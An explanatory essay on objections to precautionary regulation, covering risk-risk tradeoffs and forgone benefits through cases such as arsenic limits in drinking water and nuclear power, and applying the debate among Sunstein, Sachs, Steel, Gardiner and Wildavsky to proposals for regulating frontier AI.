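# Risk-risk tradeoffs and forgone benefits as objections to precautionary AI regulation

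## What the objection says

Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. The case for it rests largely on past failures to act. Regulators long disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved it, and the proof came too late for many of the people exposed. Critics reply that restrictions also do harm, and that the people who write them seldom count it. Lawyers, economists and political scientists developed this objection in disputes over drugs, drinking water and nuclear power, well before it became an argument about AI.

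### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Such regulation is based on the precautionary principle, which has many versions that differ considerably in what they require. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not oblige a government to do anything in particular, and the word "cost-effective" already allows governments to consider what a measure would cost.

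The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, in the United States. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains their statement, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It says the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof". It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. It does call for examining every alternative, including no action, so it allows some weighing of options, but the activity stays restricted by default until the proponent has shown that it is safe.

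Under the strong form, the proponent has to prove safety up to some threshold, where previously the opponent had to prove harm up to some threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Critics sometimes read the strong form as a demand for absolute certainty, which no technology could meet, but the entry treats this as a misconception. Shifting the burden also gives companies a reason to research safety, because they must collect evidence for it before they can sell a product. They have little incentive to look for dangers when they may sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous.

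In "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein places the versions of the precautionary principle on a continuum, with weak ones "to which no reasonable person could object" at one end. He objects to the strong versions at the other end, which he thinks forbid every option, including regulation.

### Precaution applied to AI

One proposed precaution, in Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), is to require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. Most current proposals instead cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and would require tests before release or limit development itself. Lorica (2026) surveyed them in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, shortly before the American midterm elections. The most ambitious would prohibit "superintelligence" or pause recursive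 self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process of building better AI systems. Others would require a laboratory to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one, or give outside evaluators access to unreleased models. One would require a model to be in public use for three to nine months before a laboratory could use it for its own research.

Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but his doubts about that last proposal do not depend on either view. Public use may reveal little about what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. If so, the rule would cause months of delay and remove hardly any of the danger it targets. He considers short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise.

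Actual law is much milder. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would go further and let a judge in Washington halt a model, but only against an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). This nearly reverses Wingspread, since the model stays in use unless someone can show that disaster is close. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's chief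 executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for pacing, or developing frontier AI more slowly without stopping. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

### Three separate objections

People who object to such measures often run three arguments together, and they need pulling apart because they fail in different ways.

A rule that reduces one danger can create another. The terms for this come from Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book of case studies by researchers at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The target risk is the danger that a rule aims to reduce. A countervailing risk is a danger that the rule itself creates or increases, and a risk-risk tradeoff is the comparison of the two. Airbags are a good example. Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) cites American government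 figures from 1997 showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, but the ratio on the passenger's side was only about five to one, and airbags that protected adults were killing children. The totals don't show this transfer of danger from one group to another.

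Such a tradeoff need not be permanent. Engineers can build airbags that adjust to the occupant, and parents can put children in the back seat, which lowers both risks. Wiener calls this a "risk-superior" move. Still, he thought three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly helped more than it had hurt, though he conceded that this is hard to test. He also warned that some alleged tradeoffs are exaggerated.

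Another objection is that rules can lead to forgone benefits, which are goods that would have existed without the restriction. Wiener again uses the example of asbestos. A ban prevents cancers, but it might also deprive car makers of the best brake lining and so cause more road deaths. He classes this as a countervailing risk, and the distinction between the two is thin. It is clearer with new technologies, where the lost good never existed. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a hypothetical modern regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine, already knowing about global warming. The regulator might well refuse, which would also prevent the escape from general scarcity that industry made possible. The OECD answers that the regulator could instead allow small trials, or grant permission with regular reviews.

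The last objection is that one country's rules do not bind its rivals, so restraint at home may let a less careful foreign developer take the lead. Unlike the other two, this objection could be sound even if the rules had no side effects on the people they govern.

Daniel Castro, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), represents the think tanks that want safety measures without a slowdown. The commentator Elliot Leavy focuses on rivals, arguing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that the plan would benefit China.

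### The basic sum

All three objections bear on one calculation:

**net effect = target risk removed − countervailing risk added − benefits forgone**

As a hypothetical example, suppose an activity carries a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths. A rule that halves the chance prevents 50 expected deaths. Suppose the rule creates no new danger but delays by two years a treatment that would save 30 lives a year, so 60 people die who would have lived. The net effect is 50 − 0 − 60 = −10, an expected loss of ten lives.

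If the accident would instead kill 1,000,000 people and nothing else changes, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. The rule avoids 5,000 of them and the delay still causes 60, so the rule saves a net 4,940 lives in expectation.

The answer therefore depends on how bad the worst case is and how likely it is. The rule breaks even when half the chance of the accident, multiplied by its death toll, equals 60. If the accident would kill 10,000 people, the break-even chance is 1.2%, and nobody can tell 1% from 1.2% for an accident that has never occurred. If it would kill 1,000,000, the break-even chance is about one in 8,300. In that larger case, a critic of the rule has to argue that the catastrophe is extremely improbable, that the rule would barely reduce the risk, or that the benefits it delays are far greater than supposed. If the delayed treatment saved more than 2,500 lives a year, for example,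 the rule would again cause more deaths than it prevented.

Suppose half of the 1% chance comes from a rival foreign developer whom the rule cannot reach. The rule then avoids 25 deaths in the small case and 2,500 in the large one. This weakens the case for the rule when the possible catastrophe is small, but the large case still clearly favours it. To reverse that result, the critic must show that the restraint makes the rival more dangerous. If taking the lead raised the rival's own chance of causing the catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, that would add 3,000 expected deaths, and the rule would increase expected deaths by 560 overall. "They will build it anyway" is thus a weaker argument than it sounds when the possible catastrophe is large. The argument has force if rivals would build it less safely, or sooner, because others held back.

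The critics' calculation counts a rule's harmful side effects but omits the helpful ones, a bias that Rascoff and Revesz complained of in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). A stricter limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for instance, cleaned the air as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Such gains belong in the calculation. A rule that made AI companies contain their models more securely would presumably also make those models harder to steal. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) agrees that both kinds of side effect should be counted and points out that his 1995 book with Graham had already called for this.

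A deeper dispute is whether to multiply probabilities by outcomes at all, since a new technology may have no good probability to use. Some defenders of precaution instead use maximin, a rule from decision theory that ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin everywhere would be absurdly cautious, because it means giving up any gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose proposal the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, limits it to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the threat is credible, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the people deciding care little for gains above the minimum that caution guarantees. The objection from forgone benefits challenges the last condition, because it is hard to care little about saving sixty patients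 who would otherwise die waiting for a treatment.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who cannot be sure will sometimes make either a needless restriction, which holds back something safe or beneficial, or a missed danger, which allows something harmful. Authors disagree over which of these to call a type I error, so the plain names are safer. Without better evidence, a regulator who tries harder to avoid one error will make more of the other, much as a virus scanner set to catch every malicious program will also block some harmless ones.

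The victims of a missed danger are usually easier to see than the victims of a delay. Someone injured by an approved product can be identified and may sue, and the official who approved it has to answer for the decision. When someone dies because a treatment came late, the death is attributed to the disease, and no record links it to the delay. Critics of drug regulation call these dead the "invisible graveyard". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, also cites Sunstein's suggestion that loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than missed gains, leads people to focus on the harm a technology may do and overlook the good that controls prevent. If that is right, regulators are persistently tempted to restrict too much.

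The historical record does not clearly support this. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless restrictions and found that only four were: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. However, they counted a restriction as needless only if scientists had at least "high confidence" that the suspected danger did not exist, and they put risk-risk tradeoffs in a separate category. A rule against a real danger can still cause more deaths than it prevents, as in the first worked example above, but it would not be among the mistakes they counted. Their findings are evidence against the claim that regulators constantly act on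 dangers that don't exist, but they don't show whether precautionary rules prevent more harm than they cause.

The victims of missed dangers are not always visible either. Participants at Wingspread worried that people harmed by a product struggle to prove what harmed them. A cancer that appears decades after exposure is also hard to trace to its cause. The largest risks lose the advantage of visible victims altogether. Wiener argues that a threat to civilization is too rare for people to learn from and too vast to arouse the sympathy they feel for a single identified victim. He concludes that such risks make the strongest case for acting in advance, provided that someone also checks whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

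## Arsenic in drinking water: Sunstein's charge that strong precaution forbids every option

Sunstein argues that strong precaution rules out every decision, whereas critics usually say that it leads to bad ones. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), a law review article, he calls the strong form "literally paralyzing", because anyone who applied it to everything could neither regulate a danger nor leave it alone.

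By the strong form he means a rule that requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. "Possible" still requires some scientific plausibility, so a lone crank cannot trigger the rule, but the threshold is very low. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Strong precaution forbids any step that might plausibly cause serious harm.
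2. Leaving a suspected danger unregulated might plausibly cause serious harm.
3. Regulating it, strictly or mildly, might also plausibly cause serious harm.
4. Strong precaution therefore forbids regulation, inaction and every compromise between them.

Supporters of precaution accept that inaction can be dangerous, so Sunstein's charge depends mainly on the claim that regulation is dangerous too. He describes three ways a rule can cause harm. It can lead to forgone benefits, a point for which he cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose own argument rests on trial and error. It can push people towards a substitute that carries its own risks. It also costs money, which may shorten lives because richer people tend to be healthier. Under the strong principle, a plausible possibility of harm is enough, so Sunstein does not have to prove that any of these harms will happen.

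Ground-level ozone is one of Sunstein's clearer examples. It may harm and even kill people at low concentrations, but there is also evidence that it protects them against skin cancer and cataracts. Precaution therefore seems to call both for strict limits on ozone and for leaving it alone.

### The arsenic limit

Sunstein wrote soon after a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. The limit had been 50 parts per billion, the Clinton administration had sought to lower it to 10, and the incoming Bush administration had to decide whether to do so. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous arsenic is at low doses, so estimates of the lives the lower limit would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year. It would cost more than $200 million a year, or about $1.8 million to $40 million for each life saved.

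Someone who applied strong precaution to the arsenic alone would choose a limit of 10 parts per billion or lower, which could also kill people.

Under a stricter arsenic limit, some people might lose their public water supply. In April 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that natural arsenic in parts of the West and Midwest reached 700 parts per billion or more. She said the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close, and their customers had dug wells and ended up with worse water. Sunstein doesn't estimate how many people a stricter limit would push onto such wells, but even a small number would matter. The EPA assumed that risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. On that assumption, a household that moved from water at 50 parts per billion to a well at 700 would add about as much risk as 16 households would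 avoid by going from 50 to 10.

The rule's cost of $200 million a year could itself cause deaths by lowering incomes. Sunstein cites estimates of one extra death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory spending, which imply about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. In the most pessimistic pairing of these figures with the estimates of lives saved, the rule saves 5 people and kills 29. In the most optimistic, it saves 112 and kills 4. These calculations are shaky because illness causes poverty as well as resulting from it, and some economists think such deaths are possible but unlikely. Sunstein himself endorses none of the estimates.

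Even the assumption that no dose is safe may be less cautious than it looks. Some toxic substances appear to benefit health in very small amounts, and a regulator who wrongly assumed they were harmful at every dose would make people sicker by removing them. Sunstein does not claim that arsenic is one of these substances.

The Bush administration eventually kept the limit of 10 parts per billion, which took effect in 2006. A regulator weighing the lives saved against the lives lost could reasonably have backed it, because across most of the range of estimates the rule prevents more deaths than the expense of complying would cause. Strong precaution, followed to the letter, would have ruled out any limit, because every one of them might lead to deaths.

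### Why people miss the conflict

Sunstein argues that many people find the principle useful, even though it forbids every option, because they apply it to only part of the problem. He blames several habits of mind. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, so air travel worries them more than heat waves do. They mind losses more than missed gains. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, for example, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, and Sunstein thinks they probably put themselves in more danger. Many people also believe that nature is benign, which makes a new technology look riskier than whatever it would replace. And they tend to look at one problem at a time and overlook a rule's effects on the rest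 of the system.

Arsenic fits this account only partly. It is a notorious poison, so it comes to mind easily, and few people who hear of a stricter limit will think of a small water company going out of business. But the arsenic Whitman described was natural, so a public that trusted nature should not have worried much about it.

Sunstein acknowledges that some biases also lead people to take too little precaution. Officials neglect dangers that will appear only after they have left office. People are unrealistically optimistic, and they sometimes treat a small risk as no risk because thinking about it makes them anxious. The legal scholar David Dana defends the precautionary principle as a corrective for people who put off a certain loss today even when accepting it would prevent a larger but uncertain one later. So the psychology may explain how someone overlooks a tradeoff, but it is little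 help in choosing between 10 and 50 parts per billion.

### Sachs: a burden that the proponent can meet

The legal scholar Noah Sachs thinks that Sunstein has refuted a position hardly anyone holds. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) traces Sunstein's definition to two of the most extreme statements on record. One is from Senate testimony by the president of Friends of the Earth. The other came out of a European conference on the seas, whose delegates would have stopped an activity on "even a small amount of doubt" if the worst possible outcome was serious enough.

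Under Sachs's own version of the strong principle, the government should by default regulate any activity that poses a *serious* threat, even if the science is incomplete. The activity's proponent can overcome that default by showing that the risk is acceptable. Legislators decide what "acceptable" means, and they could define it by a cost-benefit test, with the company doing the analysis. The default doesn't have to be a ban, since a warning label or a restriction on location might be enough. American law already treats new drugs and pesticides this way, and regulators approve many of both.

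This answers the charge of paralysis as a matter of logic, because an official can lift the presumption when a set standard is met. Putting the burden of proof on the government can also keep it ignorant of the risks. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, officials had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Thirty-five years later, according to Sachs, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce.

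The tradeoffs remain, however, because people will go without things that would have helped them if legislators demand too much proof or if proof takes years to gather. Sachs agrees that legislators should look for such losses, but he thinks they can seldom calculate them, because an agency will write the detailed rules years later. His point is fair for a statute covering thousands of chemicals, but less persuasive for a single numerical limit, where an agency already has estimates.

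The scheme also has a gap when applied to arsenic. Nobody is proposing to put arsenic in the water, so there is no obvious proponent to bear the burden of proof. A town cannot reasonably shut off its taps until the supplier proves the water safe. Someone has to set a limit for arsenic, and a rule about who bears the burden of proof does not determine what that limit should be.

### Steel: a precaution must pass its own test

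In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel takes the charge more seriously and rejects several easy answers to it. One is to ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this fails whenever the evidence for the precaution's side effects meets the threshold too. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel replies that anyone deciding how hospitals should use antibiotics plainly ought to consider resistance.

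A third reply relies on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If so, perhaps regulators should worry more about harm from a chemical than about the side effects of restricting it. Steel thinks this gets the duties backwards, because a government acts when it passes a regulation. The deaths the regulation causes would therefore count as harm done, while the deaths it prevents would fall under the weaker duty to prevent harm.

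His own solution starts from the observation that any use of the principle has to fill in three blanks:

- a **harm condition**, which is how bad the possible outcome must be;
- a **knowledge condition**, which is how good the evidence must be;
- a **recommended precaution**, which is what to do when both conditions hold.

Different cases may call for different versions of the precautionary principle, but no version may let scientific uncertainty be a standing excuse for not acting against a serious threat. A precaution must also be *consistent*, meaning that the version used to justify it does not also recommend against it. And it should be *efficient*, meaning that regulators should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

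Climate change shows how this works. Suppose the chosen version of the precautionary principle is to restrict anything that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Warming could severely harm many millions of people, so this version supports cutting emissions. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Steel does not regard that as a catastrophe, so the same version gives no reason to restrict the tax.

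Steel mentions arsenic only in passing, but his test applies to it readily. Three possible versions give three different results, leaving aside the unknown number of people who would turn to wells:

| Harm condition (evidence: a plausible mechanism) | Keeping the limit at 50 | Lowering it to 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deaths | Ruled out: up to 112 deaths a year | Ruled out: up to 29 deaths a year from the cost | Inconsistent |
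| At least 50 deaths a year | Ruled out | Allowed | Lower the limit |
| A catastrophe | Allowed | Allowed | No precaution required |

The middle version justifies the limit of 10 without contradicting itself, so Sunstein is wrong that precaution must forbid every option. If both limits dealt with the threat, efficiency would then favour 10 over 5 because 10 is cheaper. But the threshold of 50 deaths looks chosen to produce this result. A threshold of 20 would have ruled out both limits again, and Steel's scheme provides no basis for choosing 50.

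Asking for better evidence does not settle the matter either. A stricter knowledge condition would exclude the deaths attributed to regulatory cost, because the statistical link between the two is disputed. It might also exclude the deaths from arsenic. The EPA assumed a linear relationship between dose and risk down to low doses, partly because it lacked the data for a better model.

In a 2019 review of Steel's book, the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem finds the overall answer convincing but notes that applying it requires value judgments. Steel defends precaution on the grounds that, historically, long and damaging delays have been common and harmful overreactions rare. Boyer-Kassem objects that this record, as Steel presents it, supports a principle about catastrophes, while Steel applies the principle much more widely. If Boyer-Kassem is right, the historical argument does not support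 the version with a threshold of 50 deaths.

Sunstein had also foreseen this sort of repair. He wrote that once supporters amend the principle to avoid paralysis, it becomes less distinctive and starts to resemble an ordinary weighing of health gains against health harms. He is partly right, because applying the consistency test requires looking at what the precaution itself would do. But Steel's test still differs in that a regulator does not need a probability for every outcome and may not wait indefinitely for one.

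### Gardiner: maximin, but only sometimes

Gardiner avoids the contradiction by narrowing the principle. His *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) builds on maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. He illustrates it with two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much wiser. But you might well choose the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that the slap was almost certain.

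He therefore sets four conditions, which in short confine the rule to credible threats of disaster whose probability is unknown and which people can avoid without giving up much they care about. The conditions come largely from the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. When they hold, the rule is unlikely to forbid every option, because a precaution that requires people to give up so little will seldom be a disaster itself.

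Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to the arsenic case, which doesn't come close to meeting the principle's conditions. A range of estimates is available, the worst case is about a hundred deaths a year, and $200 million is a substantial sum.

Sunstein thinks this is true of most cases that governments argue about. If a dollar would remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, everyone would pay it and nobody would need a principle. Gardiner's leading example is climate change, where he considers the cost of stabilising emissions manageable. Sunstein replies that a serious attempt to eliminate the worst case would greatly raise energy prices, and so increase unemployment and poverty. Steel adds that the "core" cases are too easy to show which decision rule to follow once caution requires large sacrifices, because several rival rules give the same answer in them.

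*There Is No Core to Precaution* (2009) argues that precaution is a loose collection of practices with no common core, which nobody can rank from weak to strong. *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* (2023) bases precaution instead on the claim that people may reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities. Applied to arsenic, this reasoning could let a regulator give extra weight to the estimate of 112 lives without ignoring other estimates, but the regulator would also have to give extra weight to the higher estimates of deaths from the rule.

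### The formal dispute

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson turned the charge of incoherence into a theorem. His claim differs from Sunstein's. He argued that precaution conflicts with *other* principles of rational choice, whether or not it conflicts with itself. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four requirements that Peterson proved cannot all hold:

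- **Precaution:** if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other.
- **Trade-offs:** if the non-fatal outcomes become less favourable, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance:** never prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Ordering:** it is possible to rank all the acts consistently.

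Boyer-Kassem mainly contests the trade-off requirement. He argues that the principle rests on the idea that fatal outcomes are different in kind and that ordinary gains cannot compensate for them. Someone who believes that will reject the requirement from the start, so no contradiction arises. He also faults Peterson's wording of precaution because it considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Following it could lead a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant to accept a dozen small dangers to avoid one larger one, even if the small dangers were more likely to kill them in total.

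Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict does not depend on most of Peterson's assumptions. He still derives a contradiction after dropping dominance and the complete ranking, allowing for values and likelihoods that cannot be compared, and weakening the trade-off requirement. The weaker requirement is only that there be one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which it is acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

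The dispute is therefore over whether a better chance of something good can ever justify a noticeably higher chance of disaster. Anyone who answers "never" has a consistent but very demanding principle. For those who answer "sometimes", Stewart explores using precaution as a second step. A decision maker would first weigh the trade-offs under every reasonable set of probabilities, keep each option that comes out best under at least one of them, and then use precaution to choose among those options. One of his examples of this kind of uncertainty is whether slowing AI research would help avert human extinction or delay large improvements in millions of lives.

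### What Sunstein allows

Sunstein is much less hostile to precaution than the word "paralyzing" suggests. In the 2003 article he says that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and would justify spending a lot of money, even though the expected toll is one death. He observes that most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,980, and that governments may sensibly buy similar insurance.

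Sunstein later proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which officials would identify worst-case scenarios and act against the catastrophic ones, but only if the cost is not huge and the effort does not draw resources away from more pressing problems. Sachs objects that these conditions leave very little room for precaution, because almost anything that reduces a catastrophic risk will be expensive.

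More recently Sunstein has turned to Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. Some decisions don't require probabilities. If a technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the odds, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But comparing the ranges doesn't settle whether to ban a technology when its possible costs run up to human extinction and its possible benefits are also enormous. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

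Maximin is one possible way to fill the gap. Many economists have dismissed it on the ground that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it, but Sunstein thinks this objection fails because it assumes that people have the probabilities they lack. He worries more about what people would give up by following maximin. A society that spent heavily to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for dangers that are merely very bad and 90% likely to occur. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety, a loss that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to model. AI therefore does not meet Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they give up.

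Sunstein ends up with a rough comparison that does not need probabilities. One weighs how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other against how much one would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one policy could turn out anywhere from −5 to +10 and another anywhere from −6 to +15. Maximin requires choosing the first. That is sensible if the gap between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but foolish if the gap is trivial and the extra 5 in the best case would transform people's lives. He even allows for the opposite rule, choosing the option with the best possible outcome, when the worst cases are about equal and one best case is far better.

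Sunstein does consider strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. He also sees reason for modesty, because earlier writers applied worst-case reasoning to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and those examples now look badly out of date.

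### Whether the charge reaches AI proposals

Most AI measures are far too weak to be incoherent in Sunstein's sense, which is to forbid every option. He describes a "disclosure" version of precaution that closely resembles the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a company can comply with those and keep building. Anthropic's draft federal bill is even weaker as precaution, since it leaves a model in use by default. Such measures may still be useless or wasteful.

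Proposals to make a laboratory evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one are closer to Sachs's version of the strong principle. The developer has to wait but then has a way to proceed. The proposed months of public use would also end on a known date. The objection to these rules is that the delay may do more harm than it prevents. That depends on the amount of harm on each side, so it could be true of one rule and false of another.

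A ban on superintelligence is the hardest case for supporters of precaution. Suppose they justify it with the rule that society should prohibit anything that could cause a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism. A ban in one country fails Steel's consistency test because it could plausibly cause a catastrophe too, by letting a less careful developer elsewhere build superintelligence first. An enforceable worldwide ban would avoid that problem, but it might delay medical advances long enough for the resulting deaths to count as a catastrophe. Supporters can respond by demanding stronger evidence before either danger counts, or by arguing that one catastrophe is much likelier or much worse than the other. Both responses are legitimate, but they require comparing the risks instead of relying on "better safe than sorry".

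Opponents of a ban have to make the same comparison. Sunstein says strong precaution forbids inaction too, so if the paralysis argument defeats the case for a ban, it also defeats any precautionary case for having no rules. Opponents sometimes cite the argument as though it favoured leaving AI companies alone.

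## Nuclear power: Wildavsky's case for trial and error, and what reactor shutdowns cost

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that precaution makes people less safe. This is an empirical claim, unlike Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. Wildavsky made the case in "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", an article in *American Scientist* in early 1979, and developed it into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988). Nuclear power was an obvious test of his claim, and the test came within weeks of the article.

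### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Some radioactive gas escaped, though too little to have a clear effect on the health of people nearby. Wildavsky (1979) responded four days later in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the same magazine, and concluded that the accident had not refuted him.

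Wildavsky argued that people learn by making mistakes, so a society that forbids mistakes stops learning. He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they can guarantee it will do no harm. Under that rule "you can't do anything new at all", and he thought both the steam engine and the nuclear reactor would have failed it. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. Later ones are safer because engineers have found the faults in the early ones, which they can't do if nobody builds any. A guarantee of safety is also extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical accident after another.

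He also rejected the milder advice to err on the side of caution. A risk assessment already accounts for how likely each outcome is and how bad people think it would be, so adding "let's be conservative" at the end counts their fear of the worst outcomes twice. Wildavsky said he had no special attachment to nuclear power. He wanted people to compare it with the other energy sources they could afford over the next decade, all of which had dangers too.

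Three Mile Island fits his account fairly well. The country survived the accident, and the industry responded by retraining operators and setting up a body to share reports of malfunctions. But the accident also exposed a weakness in the theory, because the lesson of an earlier, less serious error hadn't reached the people who needed it. Eighteen months before, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made much the same mistake. No serious harm followed, as the reactor was running at low power. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

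### Why preventing small errors could lead to larger ones

Wildavsky distinguished between two broad strategies. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it, while resilience means being able to cope with a danger once it has appeared and recover from it. In an Econlib article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation depends on knowing what harm will occur, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They write that resilience depends on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use against a problem nobody foresaw.

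*Searching for Safety* bases its preference for resilience on three premises, which the sociologist Short (1990) sets out in a critical review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. The first is that certainty is never available. The second is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm. Jogging was one of Wildavsky's favourite examples, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, an admiring essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation. Some joggers die of heart attacks while running, but joggers as a group are less likely to die of heart disease than sedentary people.

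According to the third and more contentious premise, the "rule of sacrifice", a system can stay stable as a whole only if its parts are free to take risks and sometimes fail. For instance, a government that rescues every large company from bankruptcy may leave the economy unable to adapt when conditions change.

In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky already described most of the mechanism by which preventing small errors could leave a society exposed to large ones. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from. Money spent on hypothetical dangers is unavailable for real emergencies. The expense of proving safety also drives out small producers, leaving the activity to a few large organisations, which are likely to respond to a surprise slowly and all in the same way. Serious accidents might then become rarer, but those that did happen would be more likely to be catastrophic.

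In the book, Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience when people can predict a change and know what to do about it. A river that floods every spring meets both conditions, so a town beside it should build a levee. If either condition fails, as usually happens with new technologies, he would rely more on resilience, because a precaution based on a wrong prediction or a poor remedy may do more harm than good.

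Short accepts much of this but doubts the evidence for the general claim. Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer even as it introduces new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many supposedly new hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered. Governments also helped to lower death rates by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation, so the long fall in mortality can't show whether trial and error or anticipation was responsible. Short also complains that Wildavsky totals benefits and harms across the population and pays little attention to who bears them. For example, a family living beside a plant may reasonably object to bearing the harm from errors that everyone else learns from.

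### Richer is safer

To support the argument about resources, Wildavsky (1980) pointed out in *Richer is Safer* that every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 had come with a fall in deaths from accident and disease, "except possibly at the highest levels". A second version of the essay, with the same title (Wildavsky, 1981), added British figures in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. The deaths attributed to regulatory cost in the arsenic dispute depend on this link between wealth and mortality. Companies pass on the cost of a rule through higher prices or lower wages, and families then have less to spend on medical care, better food or a safer car.

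To estimate the deaths that a rule causes in this way, analysts divide its cost by the loss of income that leads to one death:

**induced deaths = total cost of the rule ÷ cost that induces one death**

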